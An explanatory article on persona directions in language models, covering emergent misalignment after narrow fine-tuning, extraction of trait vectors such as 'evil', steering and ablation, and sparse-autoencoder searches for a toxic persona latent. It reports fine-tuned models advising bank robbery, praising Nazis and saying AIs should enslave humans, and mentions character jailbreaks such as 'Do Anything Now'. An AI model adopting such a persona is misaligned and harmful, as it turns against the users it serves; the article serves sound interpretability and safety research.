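# Persona directions in language models: how to find them and test whether dispositions reside there

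## What persona directions are and what is claimed for them

A persona direction is a direction in the space of a language model's internal numbers along which the model's behaviour seems to change in character, say from honest towards malicious. Researchers looked for these directions because training a model on one subject can change its behaviour on unrelated subjects. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers further trained GPT-4o, one of the company's chat models, on wrong answers to questions about car maintenance. When asked for ten ways to get money quickly, the original model suggested freelance work and selling valuables, but the retrained model's list began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

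Bad advice about cars teaches nothing about bank robbery, so the extra training probably didn't teach this answer as a separate habit. It more likely changed something that many answers share. That could be a disposition, a tendency to behave in a certain way across many tasks, such as flattering users or wishing them harm. A persona is a character that a model can write as, with its own bundle of dispositions. Chat models learn to write by default as a helpful persona, the Assistant, but they first learned from internet text full of other characters, many of them unpleasant. OpenAI suggests asking what sort of person would excel at the training task and how that person would act elsewhere. Someone who cheerfully gives ruinous car advice may well suggest robbing a bank too.

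If that is right, there should be evidence of it inside the model. A researcher would run the same unrelated prompts through the model before and after the extra training, a comparison known as model diffing, and look for an internal quantity that rose on all of them. The researcher would then increase that quantity in the original model and decrease it in the retrained one, to see whether the answers about robbing banks appear in the first and disappear from the second.

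### The finding that started the search

OpenAI was following up a discovery reported in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), which first circulated as a preprint in February 2025 and appeared in *Nature* in January 2026. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on a small extra dataset, which adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it computes. Every answer in this dataset was code with an undisclosed security hole. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new coding tasks, as intended. It also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original GPT-4o gave none. It asserted that AIs should enslave humans, and it praised Nazi ideology. With the later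 GPT-4.1, the rate of misaligned answers was about 50%. This effect is called emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad examples.

The controls make the persona explanation attractive. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. Betley and colleagues also kept the insecure code but changed the request so that the user explicitly asked for vulnerable code, for instance for teaching. The broad misalignment did not appear then either. Since only the apparent motive for writing the code had changed, they infer that it is the intent implied by the training data that spreads to other topics. These results are good evidence about behaviour, but they don't locate anything inside the model.

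The percentages are based on another language model's ratings. Betley and colleagues asked the fine-tuned model eight open-ended questions, including what it would do as ruler of the world, and sampled its answers. GPT-4o then rated each answer's alignment from 0 to 100, with lower scores for more harmful answers. A similar judge rated coherence, so that incoherent answers would not count as misaligned. Researchers usually keep only answers with a coherence score above 50 and count those with an alignment score below 30 as misaligned. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) also follows this convention. If a model gives 100 answers, of which 10 are incoherent and 18 of the other 90 score below 30 for alignment, the misalignment rate is 18 out of 90, or 20%.

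Rates from different papers are not directly comparable. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, the full paper behind OpenAI's car example, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used 44 prompts and a stricter judge, which counts a wish for more power only if it comes with malice or illegality. Judges are also not very precise. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) scored 200 answers by hand and found a rank correlation of about 0.6 with their model judge, where 1 would mean the same ordering and 0 no relation. They take this as a sign of reliability. The correlation is probably high enough for comparing averages over hundreds of answers, but too low to rely on much for any single answer.

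### Activations, directions and what one can do to them

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each layer computes a list of numbers called the activation. In GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the list has 768 entries, but three are enough to show the arithmetic.

Each layer adds its output to a running activation called the residual stream. *CircuitSteer* (2026) writes the update as h(next) = h + F(h), where F(h) is the layer's output. If the stream holds (1.5, 0, 4) and the next layer's output is (0.5, 1, 1), the stream becomes (2, 1, 5). Anything that a layer or a researcher adds to the stream stays in the sum for later layers to use, unless one of them cancels it.

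A direction is a vector in this space. Suppose the vector v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1, is associated with malice. An activation's projection onto v is how far it lies along v, calculated by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and summing the results. For the activation (2, 1, 5), the projection is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 5 = 2. An activation from a more malicious sentence might have a projection of 5. This direction combines two entries of the activation, so no single entry measures malice. In a real model, it would combine hundreds or thousands.

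Researchers compare two directions using cosine similarity, which for vectors of length 1 is the projection of one onto the other. It runs from 1 for the same direction, through 0 for directions at right angles, to −1 for opposite directions. Our v has a cosine of 0.96 with (0.8, 0.6, 0) and 0 with (0, 0, 1). In 768 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so a cosine of 0.3 is well above chance.

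One of the two main ways to find a direction, used when the trait is known in advance, is to collect activations while the model shows the trait and while it doesn't, average each set, and subtract one average from the other to get a persona vector. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) credit this method to Chen and colleagues (2025) and describe how it yields directions for traits such as evil and sycophancy. They also show that vectors with a low cosine similarity can push a model towards the same trait. In one model, OLMo-3-7B, persona vectors from very early in training had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, but still pushed the finished model towards the trait.

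A sparse autoencoder helps when nobody knows what to look for. It is a network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary, whose entries are called latents or features. Its encoder turns an activation into a long list of strengths, nearly all zero. Its decoder multiplies each latent's direction by its strength and adds up the results. If the dictionary contains v and (0, 0, 1), the autoencoder might rewrite (2, 1, 5) as 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 5 × (0, 0, 1), or (1.2, 1.6, 5). This is close, but anyone who looks only at the latents will miss the error of (0.8, −0.6, 0). *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) used autoencoders with about 32,000 latents, 32 of them active at a time, for GPT-2's 768-number activations. OpenAI used a much larger autoencoder to find its persona feature in GPT-4o, a latent that is active on quotations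 from morally dubious characters.

Once researchers have found a direction, they can intervene on it by steering or ablation. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs. Adding 3v to (2, 1, 5) gives (3.8, 3.4, 5), and the projection rises from 2 to 5. Ablation removes the component along the direction. Subtracting 2v from (2, 1, 5) leaves (0.8, −0.6, 5), which has a projection of zero and the same components perpendicular to v as before. With a sparse autoencoder, researchers can subtract only what the chosen latents contribute and leave the rest of the original activation unchanged, as in the GPT-2 work.

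The strength of a push has to be judged relative to the size of the model's activations. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), a study of sycophancy, used coefficients of 2,000 on Gemma and 200 on Qwen for the same kind of steering. Moskvoretskii and colleagues therefore express the push as a fraction of the typical length of an activation. Our (2, 1, 5) has a length of about 5.5, so adding 3v is a push of about 0.55 by this measure. Large pushes damage the text as well as changing its character. OpenAI's researchers, who compare steering to a "blunt instrument", found that GPT-4o sometimes rambled or broke off when steered strongly enough to make it misaligned.

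### Four claims that can fail separately

The statement that a model's dispositions reside in persona directions runs together at least four claims:

1. The direction causes the behaviour.
2. Fine-tuning changes behaviour by moving the model along the direction.
3. A few directions suffice for many traits and many training sets.
4. The directions can be changed while skills and knowledge stay.

Each of these claims could be true without the next. For example, showing that adding a vector makes GPT-4o malicious does not yet explain how training on the car advice made it malicious.

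A direction can track a trait almost perfectly without causing it. In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026), a single direction at the last layer separated aligned from misaligned activations with 99.6% accuracy in each of four model families fine-tuned on insecure code. But when that direction was subtracted to suppress the bad behaviour, comparisons with random, orthogonal and wrong-layer directions confirmed a specific effect in only three of the four. Accuracy at separating activations is therefore the wrong test of causation. It would count against causation if steering along the direction did no more than steering along a random vector of the same length, or if the trait survived ablation. These two results mean different things, because a trait that survives ablation but responds to steering also has some other route to the output.

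Fine-tuning changes weights and steering changes activations, so the claim that fine-tuning works by moving the model along the direction needs an explanation. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) provides one. A common, lightweight form of fine-tuning trains a small add-on to the weights, and this add-on can learn to add one constant vector to the residual stream on every token. If that vector is a multiple of v, fine-tuning is the same as steering along v. Whether this happens in a given case has to be measured. Suppose that fine-tuning adds (1.8, 2.4, 0) to every activation. This is exactly 3v, so the claim holds. If fine-tuning instead adds (1.8, 2.4, 4), the projection onto v still rises by 3, but the shift has a larger component, of length 4, perpendicular to v, and that component may cause the change in behaviour. It would count against the claim if a fine-tuned model's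 projection had risen but the model stayed just as malicious after someone pushed the projection back down. A model that turned malicious with no rise in projection would be even stronger evidence against it.

Li and colleagues found that fine-tuned models gave less evil answers to prompts that lay further from the training data in the original model's activation space. The average rank correlation was −0.73 across 12 pairings of model and training set. This complicates the idea that fine-tuning moves a model into an evil persona by a constant shift, which on the simplest reading would make it evil about everything. I don't think it refutes the idea, since later layers can turn one shift into different behaviour on different prompts.

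The hope that a few directions will work for many training sets rests largely on Soligo and colleagues (2025). As Li and colleagues describe that work, models that became misaligned after training on different datasets had misalignment directions with cosines mostly above 0.8. Li and colleagues report evidence against the claim: some directions have low cosines with each other, and a direction from one model can fail to repair another. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from bad medical advice and risky financial advice had a cosine of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had one of −0.04. Ablating the medical model's own direction cut its misalignment rate from 4.48% to 1.30%, while ablating the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.28%. The increase is surprising, because removing an unrelated direction should do very little. The result comes from one model and one pair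 of datasets, but it is enough to rule out a single direction that works everywhere.

The same claim extends to many traits, for which the evidence is of a different kind. If a few directions are enough to account for these traits, models with the same overall misalignment rate should tend to misbehave in similar ways. Domingues and colleagues tracked eight behaviours, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination, and found that models with nearly the same overall rate can have very different profiles. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), the standard extraction method found no direction for certain traits, but a vector borrowed from a related fine-tuned model could recover one, so a failed extraction does not prove that the direction is absent. By contrast, *The Assistant Axis* (2026) links the default persona to one direction.

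The claim that dispositions can be separated from skills matters most in practice, because a developer wants to remove the malice and keep the competence. The claim would fail if every push strong enough to change the trait also reduced the model's performance in, say, mathematics or factual recall by a comparable share. Betley and colleagues found some reason to doubt it when they checked a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, every 10 steps of fine-tuning. Its skill at the coding task and its misalignment both kept growing, and stopping early at any point they checked would not have kept the skill without the misalignment. They describe the two as closely intertwined. But two things can grow together in training and still be located in different parts of the model, so this result tells us more about when to stop training than about what steering can do.

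Knowledge may be harder to separate from persona than skill is. Beckmann and Butlin cite work by Lampinen and colleagues (2026) on a direction that encodes whether the model represents a claim as true, and whose readings depended on the persona. A change of persona could alter which facts the model treats as true even if all of them are still in the weights. A test of factual recall would then show a loss after steering, and researchers would need further work to tell whether the model had lost the fact or was writing as someone who denies it. Damage can also be mistaken for a change of character, because a model that has lost some competence gives bad answers, which a judge may score as misaligned. For this reason Domingues and colleagues measure capability, coherence and refusals alongside misalignment, and compare each fine-tuned model with the same model before fine-tuning.

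## Extracting a trait direction from contrasting prompts

Testing any of these claims for malice requires a persona vector for malice. Later papers agree on the main steps of Chen and colleagues' method for extracting one. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used it to extract a direction for evil from OLMo-3-7B as follows:

1. Describe the trait. They defined evil as actively seeking to harm, manipulate or cause suffering to humans out of malice.
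2. Write prompts that elicit the trait and prompts that suppress it. They used five pairs, each a different phrasing of the same contrast.
3. Generate answers to shared questions. They crossed 20 questions with the five phrasings, which makes 100 combinations.
4. Discard bad answers. A judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the intended character and again for coherence. Only answers scoring above 50 on both stayed in.
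5. Average the activations. At a chosen layer, they averaged the residual stream over the tokens of each answer, and then over all the answers on each side.
6. Subtract the average for the suppressing prompts from the average for the eliciting prompts.

Chen and colleagues designed the method for chat models, which take such instructions in a system prompt, the text before the conversation. OLMo-3-7B is a base model, which has only learned to continue text, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues turned the instructions into third-person descriptions of a man called Alex. One of the evil descriptions begins "Alex operates with a chillingly clear intent: to cause harm", and its counterpart describes him as a natural helper with strong ethics. They also turned a question about what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet into the start of a sentence about Alex finding it, which the model completes.

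The persona vector at a given layer is v = m⁺ − m⁻, where m⁺ is the mean activation with the trait and m⁻ is the mean without it. Suppose there are only two questions, one about the wallet and one about getting promoted. The evil answers have activations (3, 2, 2) and (3, 0, 2), with a mean of (3, 1, 2). The good answers have activations (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 0), with a mean of (1, 1, 0). Then v = (3, 1, 2) − (1, 1, 0) = (2, 0, 2). Dividing v by its length, √8 or about 2.83, gives the unit vector (0.71, 0, 0.71).

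The second entry is 2 for both wallet answers and 0 for both promotion answers, so it depends on the topic, and the subtraction removes it. This is why both characters have to answer the same questions.

A vector's length is useless as a check on the quality of an extraction, at least for comparing one trait with another. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested 50 behaviours and found that the gap between positive and negative activations, which determines the vector's length, explained about 0.2% of the variation in how well steering worked.

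### Which layer and which tokens

The formula gives a different vector at every layer. Researchers mostly use one from a middle or somewhat later layer, but the best choice varies between models. Zeng, Emami and Choi tried several layers for each of 53 traits in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, and found that steering most often worked best at layer 20 in Qwen3-8B and layer 15 in gpt-oss-20b. The choice can also vary between traits. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used layer 16 of OLMo-3-7B for evil, sycophancy and impoliteness, but layer 20 for humour.

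Searching for the best layer takes a lot of compute. Zeng and colleagues needed 9.6 hours on one GPU to try five layers at six steering strengths for each trait in Qwen3-8B. Many researchers instead reuse a layer from earlier work. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026), Tang, Murillo and colleagues did this with layer 20 for sycophancy in the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B, then scaled it by depth to layer 34 in the 48-layer Qwen2.5-14B. They acknowledge that this may not be the best layer in the larger model. *Persona Matters* (2026) fixed one layer per model for all traits. This probably weakens steering somewhat, but it makes the traits easier to compare and reduces the risk of picking a layer that happened to do well on the test questions. When the layer is tuned, evaluating the vector on fresh questions guards against that risk, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues kept a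 separate set of 20 for this.

Researchers most commonly average activations over the response tokens, because the model is behaving in character there. But evil answers contain different words from good ones, so the average also picks up this difference in wording. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) instead uses the activation at the last token of the prompt, which the wording of the answer can't affect because the model hasn't generated anything yet. However, that activation may reflect the instruction the model has just read more than any tendency to follow it.

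An average over the response can also hide large differences between tokens. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) compared the activations of the same sycophantic answers with and without the sycophancy prompt in front of them. The prompt changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. Suppose a prompt shifts two tokens in ten by (10, 0, 10) and leaves the other eight unchanged. The average shift is (2, 0, 2), which has the right direction even though no token moved by that amount. If the tokens moved in different directions, the average might not match any of them.

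### How strictly to filter

The judge's score is usually an average over the scores it might have given. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) follow Chen and colleagues in taking the probability that the judge model assigns to each whole number from 0 to 100 and computing the weighted mean. If the judge gives 80 a probability of 0.5 and 90 a probability of 0.3, the score is (0.5 × 80 + 0.3 × 90) / 0.8, or about 84. They discard the answer if the total probability of the numbers is below 0.25, as may happen when the judge is likely to report a refusal instead of a score.

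The usual threshold of 50 is a convention. A higher one would give purer examples of the trait but fewer of them, which would make the means noisier. Some researchers filter pairs of answers instead of single ones. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), a study of altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B, kept a pair only if the positive answer scored at least 50 and the negative one less than 50. For *The Assistant Axis*, Lu and colleagues extracted vectors for 240 traits and kept a trait only if at least ten pairs had scores 50 or more points apart. A pair scoring 55 and 45 would pass the altruism study's rule but wouldn't count towards the ten.

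In the toy case, filtering whole pairs keeps differences in topic out of the vector. Suppose the judge rejects only the evil answer about promotion, (3, 0, 2). The evil mean becomes (3, 2, 2), and the vector becomes (2, 1, 2). The second entry is no longer zero, so the vector points partly towards wallets. Discarding the good answer about promotion as well gives (3, 2, 2) − (1, 2, 0) = (2, 0, 2) again.

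In a check by Moskvoretskii and colleagues, human raters agreed with the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, 91% of the time. The raters compared answers that the judge had scored below 20 with answers it had scored above 70, so the check shows that the judge recognises clear cases but gives little evidence about its accuracy near 50, where the filter makes its decisions. When the researchers replaced the judge with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and extracted all four of their vectors again, each new vector had a cosine similarity of at least 0.93 with the old one, so borderline answers apparently don't affect the result much.

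### Mean difference or trained probe

One could also train a probe, a simple classifier, to tell the two sides apart from the same activations. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes a common version, logistic regression, which learns one weight for each entry of the activation. These weights form a vector that can serve as the trait direction. Because the probe is trained on every example to classify correctly, it may separate the two sides better than the line between their means does.

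The two methods often agree. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports mean cosines between the two directions of 0.98 and 0.99 for compassion in two models, and 0.94 for honesty in Llama. The cosine was only 0.80 for honesty in Qwen, where the two sides overlapped more, and the paper suggests that a probe may be preferable in such cases.

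Giving less weight to entries that vary more seems right for detecting a trait, but probably not for changing behaviour. Suppose that the third entry in the toy case has a variance of 4 among the evil answers and among the good ones, while the other two entries have a variance of 1. If the entries vary independently, a standard classifier, the Fisher discriminant, divides each entry of the mean difference by that entry's variance. This turns (2, 0, 2) into (2, 0, 0.5), which has a cosine of about 0.86 with the original. The classifier gives the first entry more weight than the third because it is the more reliable sign of evil. But the two entries change equally on average when the model turns evil, and a push along the classifier's direction would change the third only a quarter as much as the first.

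Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a series of directions running from this kind of classifier to the mean difference. To compare them fairly, they scaled each push to change the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was at least as close to the mean difference as the best direction for detection was. For one of the concepts, a direction between the two ends steered 27–56% more strongly than the mean difference, but the gain shrank or vanished when the texts for detection and steering matched. The concepts were truthfulness and sentiment, so it is still an assumption that persona traits behave the same way.

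A third method, principal component analysis, finds the direction along which the activations vary most. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) argues against it with a theoretical example in which that direction is nearly perpendicular to the one along which the behaviour changes, because most of the variation between texts is unrelated to the behaviour. The mean difference is therefore a sensible default for persona vectors, and a probe is worth training when the aim is only to detect the trait.

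### Different prompts bring out different kinds of evil

Researchers often have a language model write the contrasting prompts, and the choice of model doesn't seem to matter much. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that vectors for personality traits in LLaMA-3-8B stayed effective when different models, including small open ones, wrote the prompts. The kind of text in which the trait appears matters more than the choice of model.

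Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared three kinds of text for extracting a vector for evil. Description uses Alex's character sketch. In Dialogue, the model reads short example conversations in which Alex gives cruel or kind advice, then writes Alex's next line in a new conversation. In Narration, it reads example stories about malicious or harmless people, then continues a neutral scenario. For each method, the table gives the share of generated pairs that passed the filter, the average rise in the judge's evil score when the researchers steered OLMo-3-7B with the resulting vector, and the coherence of the steered text. Without steering, the evil score was about 1.6 out of 100.

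| Method | Pairs passing the filter | Rise in evil score | Coherence when steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 72% | 12.8 | 56.0 |
| Dialogue | 14% | 9.9 | 70.7 |
| Narration | 28% | 12.2 | 71.6 |

Description is by far the most efficient way to produce usable answers. All three methods work, but it is harder to say which vector steers best. The scores varied greatly from answer to answer, and Description's small lead came with less coherent text. The ranking is also not robust. When the researchers repeated the whole comparison with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge, Dialogue went from last place to first, with an average evil score of 21.0 against 15.9 for Description and 15.3 for Narration.

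More surprisingly, the three vectors had cosines below 0.5 with one another, although each also worked on the other two kinds of text. This is possibly because many different vectors can have the same effect. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) proves this for small pushes, where the model's response is close to linear. If the later layers ignore some direction, adding any amount of it to a persona vector changes the vector but not the output. Suppose that they ignore the second entry in the toy case. Then (2, 0, 2) and (2, 5, 2) steer identically, even though their cosine is only about 0.49. A low cosine between two extracted vectors is therefore weak evidence that they represent different things.

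But the behaviour differed between the three vectors. Moskvoretskii and colleagues sorted the evil answers using the psychologist Roy Baumeister's four facets of evil. Instrumental evil is harm done as a means to something else, such as money. Sadism is harm done for pleasure. Threatened egotism is attacking people in response to a challenge, and idealism is justifying harm on moral grounds. In OLMo-3-7B, instrumental evil was the most common facet with all three vectors. Threatened egotism was more common with the Description vector, and idealism with the Dialogue vector, which produced very little sadism.

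The example conversations may partly explain the lack of sadism. In the published ones, Alex recommends cruelty mostly for leverage, for instance advising a coworker to keep a worried colleague nervous so that the colleague tries harder to please the coworker. But in a second model, Apertus-8B, the Dialogue vector produced more sadism than the others, so the facets evidently depend on the model as well as the prompts. The measurements are also rough, because GPT-4.1 assigned the facets and the human check of its labels included only 28 positive cases, two of them for threatened egotism.

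Someone could extract a vector called "evil" and use it to look for cruelty when it mostly represents ruthlessness about money. Before computing the vector, a researcher can check for this by counting how often each facet appears in the answers that passed the filter, and can rewrite the prompts if the facet of interest is rare. Pooling answers from several kinds of text doesn't clearly make the vector stronger. In this study, the combined vector raised the evil score by 12.4, about as much as the vector from Description alone.

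### How extraction fails

The most visible failure is a refusal to play the character. When Zeng and colleagues put the word "evil" in the system prompt of gpt-oss-20b, the model would not write evil answers, so there was no positive mean from which to subtract the negative one. Counting the usable answers on each side for each question before computing the direction reveals this problem. The researchers instead took a vector from a version of the model that someone else had fine-tuned to be less scrupulous. That version's evil answers had an average evil score of 56, and its good answers averaged 4. Adding the vector to the original model raised evil scores to as much as 62, but the spread was very wide and the researchers did not test a random vector for comparison.

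Partial refusal is harder to notice. If a model hedges or half-refuses in many of its positive answers, the difference between the means will partly reflect refusal as well as the trait. Tang and colleagues found signs that persona vectors are entangled with refusal in this way. They added a hallucination vector to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct while fine-tuning it on hallucinated answers and removed the vector afterwards, a technique called preventative steering. The success rate of attempts to extract harmful content fell from 91.2% when fine-tuning without the vector to 6.3% with it, while the hallucination score was still 70%. This evidence is ambiguous, since the fine-tuning data had itself weakened the model's refusals and the vector may have only counteracted that. An easy check after steering with a new vector is to test the model on harmful requests as well as on the trait, and see whether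 its refusal rate has changed.

Incoherent answers are mainly a problem with weak models, such as base models early in pre-training. If half of the positive answers are gibberish, the vector points partly from coherent text toward gibberish. The coherence score is meant to catch this, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues computed no vector for checkpoints that failed it. A vector can still work when few pairs pass, as their Dialogue vector did with only 14% passing, but it then depends on few answers. A researcher can split the answers that passed into two random halves, compute a vector from each, and measure the cosine similarity between the two vectors. If it is low, the extraction needs more answers.

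The last failure is the hardest to rule out, because the contrast may capture style or topic along with the trait. The description of evil Alex is written like a thriller, full of quiet malice and moves on a chessboard, while the description of good Alex is written like a reference letter. A vector built from them could encode a melodramatic style as well as malice. Moskvoretskii and colleagues reduced this risk in their other two methods by matching the informal style of the example dialogues and having the stories written in plain language without metaphors.

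As a control, they also assigned answers to the evil or the good side at random before subtracting. The resulting vectors had almost no effect on evil, while the real vector's effect was three to ten times as large. The real vector's effect therefore depends on how the answers are split. But the control can't rule out that the effect comes from style, because the melodramatic answers in the real data are on the same side as the evil ones, and random assignment spreads both across the two sides.

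A better check is to hold the words fixed. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct write each answer once under a neutral prompt. The model then read that answer twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as carefully cautious. Because the answer's tokens were identical both times, its content could not cause the difference in activations. This procedure should also avoid refusals, since the model never has to write anything harmful. However, it measures how the model reads a character, which may differ from how it acts as one.

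Identical words don't fully solve the problem, because a prompt about a reckless speaker may still make the model expect a certain style. Nadaf repeated the procedure with prompts that contrasted styles and prompts that contrasted topics, using 12 pairs for each contrast so that all were equally varied. For each contrast, he looked for a small set of directions shared by four subject areas, and measured the overlap between the sets on a scale from 0 to 1. The persona directions overlapped with the style directions by 0.182 and with the topic directions by 0.097, while persona directions from different subject areas overlapped with each other by 0.513. The persona contrast therefore captured mostly something other than style, but it clearly captured some style too, since two random sets would overlap by only about 0.0016. These results come from one model and one trait.

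The same check works for a single persona vector. A researcher can extract a style vector from formal and casual answers to the same questions and compute its cosine similarity with the trait vector. If the similarity is high, the researcher can subtract the style component from the trait vector and steer again to see how much of the effect depended on style.

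## Finding persona features with a sparse autoencoder

Researchers must name a trait before they can build a persona vector for it. When GPT-4o recommends bank robbery after training on bad car advice, "evil" is an obvious trait to try, but a vector for evil doesn't show what else has changed. Wang and colleagues found that several of the directions with the strongest effect on GPT-4o's misalignment were related to sarcasm, a trait few people would have thought to write contrasting prompts for.

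With a sparse autoencoder, a researcher can measure the activation of every latent in the dictionary before and after fine-tuning, then interpret the ones that changed. This search can find only features that are in the dictionary, so its results depend on how the autoencoder was trained. Wang and colleagues trained theirs on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, using about 136 billion tokens of pre-training text. They chose the base model because they suspected that whatever makes misalignment spread had formed in pre-training. The dictionary had 2.1 million latents, with 64 active on any one token. They then applied the autoencoder, unchanged, to the chat model and its fine-tuned versions.

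### From 2.1 million latents to ten

The search had five steps:

1. Run the original and the fine-tuned model on the same 44 prompts, and average each latent's activation over all tokens outside the system message.
2. Rank the latents by how much their average rose, and keep the top 1,000. Wang and colleagues averaged the rise over nine misaligned models, eight trained on obviously wrong advice in different subjects and one on insecure code.
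3. Steer the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 latents, using a push of 0.4 times the typical size of an activation, and keep the 40 that produce the most misalignment.
4. For each of the 40, try 15 strengths from 0.05 to 0.75. Score the latent at the highest strength that leaves no more than 10% of answers incoherent.
5. Take the ten latents that produce the most misalignment, subtract each from the misaligned models, and check that misalignment falls.

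Each latent's number is its rank in the second step, so latent #10 had the tenth-largest rise.

The ranking alone is a poor guide to causes. Suppose that fine-tuning raises the average activation of a latent for bulleted lists from 1 to 4, and of a latent for malice from 0.2 to 1.2. The list latent ranks higher, but steering with it only produces more lists. Steering can distinguish the two, but it requires a new set of graded answers for each latent, which is impractical for 2.1 million latents. The ranking is therefore used only to choose a shortlist of 1,000, which would miss an important latent ranked 1,001st.

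In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) used existing autoencoders to repeat the search on four open-weight models. Most of the 200 latents whose activation rose most were related to particular tokens, the format of the prompt or the structure of a conversation. A latent's rank did not correlate with how much misalignment it produced when they steered with it.

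The limit on incoherence allows a fairer comparison between latents than a single fixed strength would, since one latent may make the text incoherent at a strength of 0.3 while another leaves it readable at 0.7. Garbled and off-topic answers both count as incoherent. The grader has a separate category for obvious satire, but it is told to score a harmful answer as harmful even if the model seems to be joking. This matters for the sarcasm latents, because a suggestion to rob a bank counts as misaligned even in a mocking voice.

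Researchers must also choose which model to compare with the misaligned one. In *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, Arditi and Chen (2025) searched Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after fine-tuning them on bad medical advice. In Llama, the latents that seemed relevant to misalignment also became more active after fine-tuning on good medical advice, though by a smaller amount. This surprised them, and they suggest with "extremely low confidence" that chat models normally suppress these latents so strongly that any fine-tuning makes them slightly more active.

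If a latent rises by 1 after fine-tuning on bad advice and by 0.7 after fine-tuning on good advice, only 0.3 of the rise is due to the advice being bad. Vetter and colleagues measure this difference directly by subtracting the activations of a model fine-tuned on good answers in the same subject. This comparison is better for explaining misalignment, but it requires a second round of fine-tuning.

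The shortlist seems largely stable across training runs. When Arditi and Chen fine-tuned each model with three random seeds, all three runs shared 145 of their top 200 latents in Llama and 158 in Qwen.

### The toxic persona and the sarcasm latents

The ten latents that Wang and colleagues ended up with are in the table, with the labels that the researchers gave them.

| Latent | Label | Text on which it is most active |
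|---|---|---|
| #10 | Toxic persona | Toxic speech and dysfunctional relationships |
| #89 | Sarcastic advice | Satire that recommends unethical or reckless schemes |
| #31 | Sarcasm/satire | Reported speech with a sarcastic tone |
| #55 | Sarcasm in fiction | Sarcastic fan fiction and comic banter |
| #340 | "What not to do" | Sarcastic descriptions of the opposite of common sense |
| #274 | Conflict in fiction | Fan fiction from many franchises |
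| #401 | Miscellaneous fiction | Narration in mixed genres |
| #249 | Understatement | Stories that play down what happens |
| #269 | Scathing review | Snarky reviews of entertainment and experiences |
| #573 | First-person narrative | Reflective first-person prose and dialogue |

Latent #10 had the strongest effect. OpenAI published some of the passages that activate it most. In one, two German servicemen laugh about firing on a crowd in a market square during the Second World War. In another, a fan-fiction character schemes to trap Harry Potter into marriage, and in a third, a man advertises a system for seducing any woman. The reader is meant to disapprove of all these speakers, who otherwise have little in common.

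When Wang and colleagues steered GPT-4o with this latent, it wrote like a comically evil character. Asked to design a religion, it proposed one based on power over others and ritual sacrifice. The researchers also used the logit lens, which compares the latent's direction with the directions that make the model output particular tokens. The closest tokens included "killing", "attackers" and "executions".

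These results would also fit a latent for harmful subjects in general. The best evidence that #10 represents a character comes from jailbreaks, prompts that people write to get round a model's safety training. Some assign the model a lawless character, such as one called "Do Anything Now". Others use different tactics, such as claiming that the user needs the information for historical research. Wang and colleagues took 15,000 jailbreak prompts and 15,000 harmless ones, and had another model pick out the jailbreaks that assign a character. They then tested how well the latent's peak activation distinguished these from the other prompts. The AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen character jailbreak has a higher peak than a randomly chosen prompt of the other kind, was 0.96 against harmless prompts and 0.93 against other jailbreaks. Guessing would give 0.5. A latent for harmful subjects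 should have been about equally active on both kinds of jailbreak.

Wang and colleagues call latents #89, #31 and #55 sarcastic persona latents. In web text, each is active on a different form of sarcasm, but in logs of real chats all three are most active when a user tells the model to be a sarcastic assistant. Their directions are not identical, but they are much more similar to one another than the directions of random latents are.

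If fine-tuning works by strengthening a sarcastic or malicious character, then strengthening that character should make the wrong answers in the training data more probable. To test this, Wang and colleagues steered the original GPT-4o with latent #10 and measured how well it predicted the fine-tuning data. Its predictions improved on every dataset of incorrect advice and got worse on almost every dataset of correct advice. Strengthening this latent would therefore have helped the model fit the incorrect data, but the test doesn't show that fine-tuning worked only or mainly in this way.

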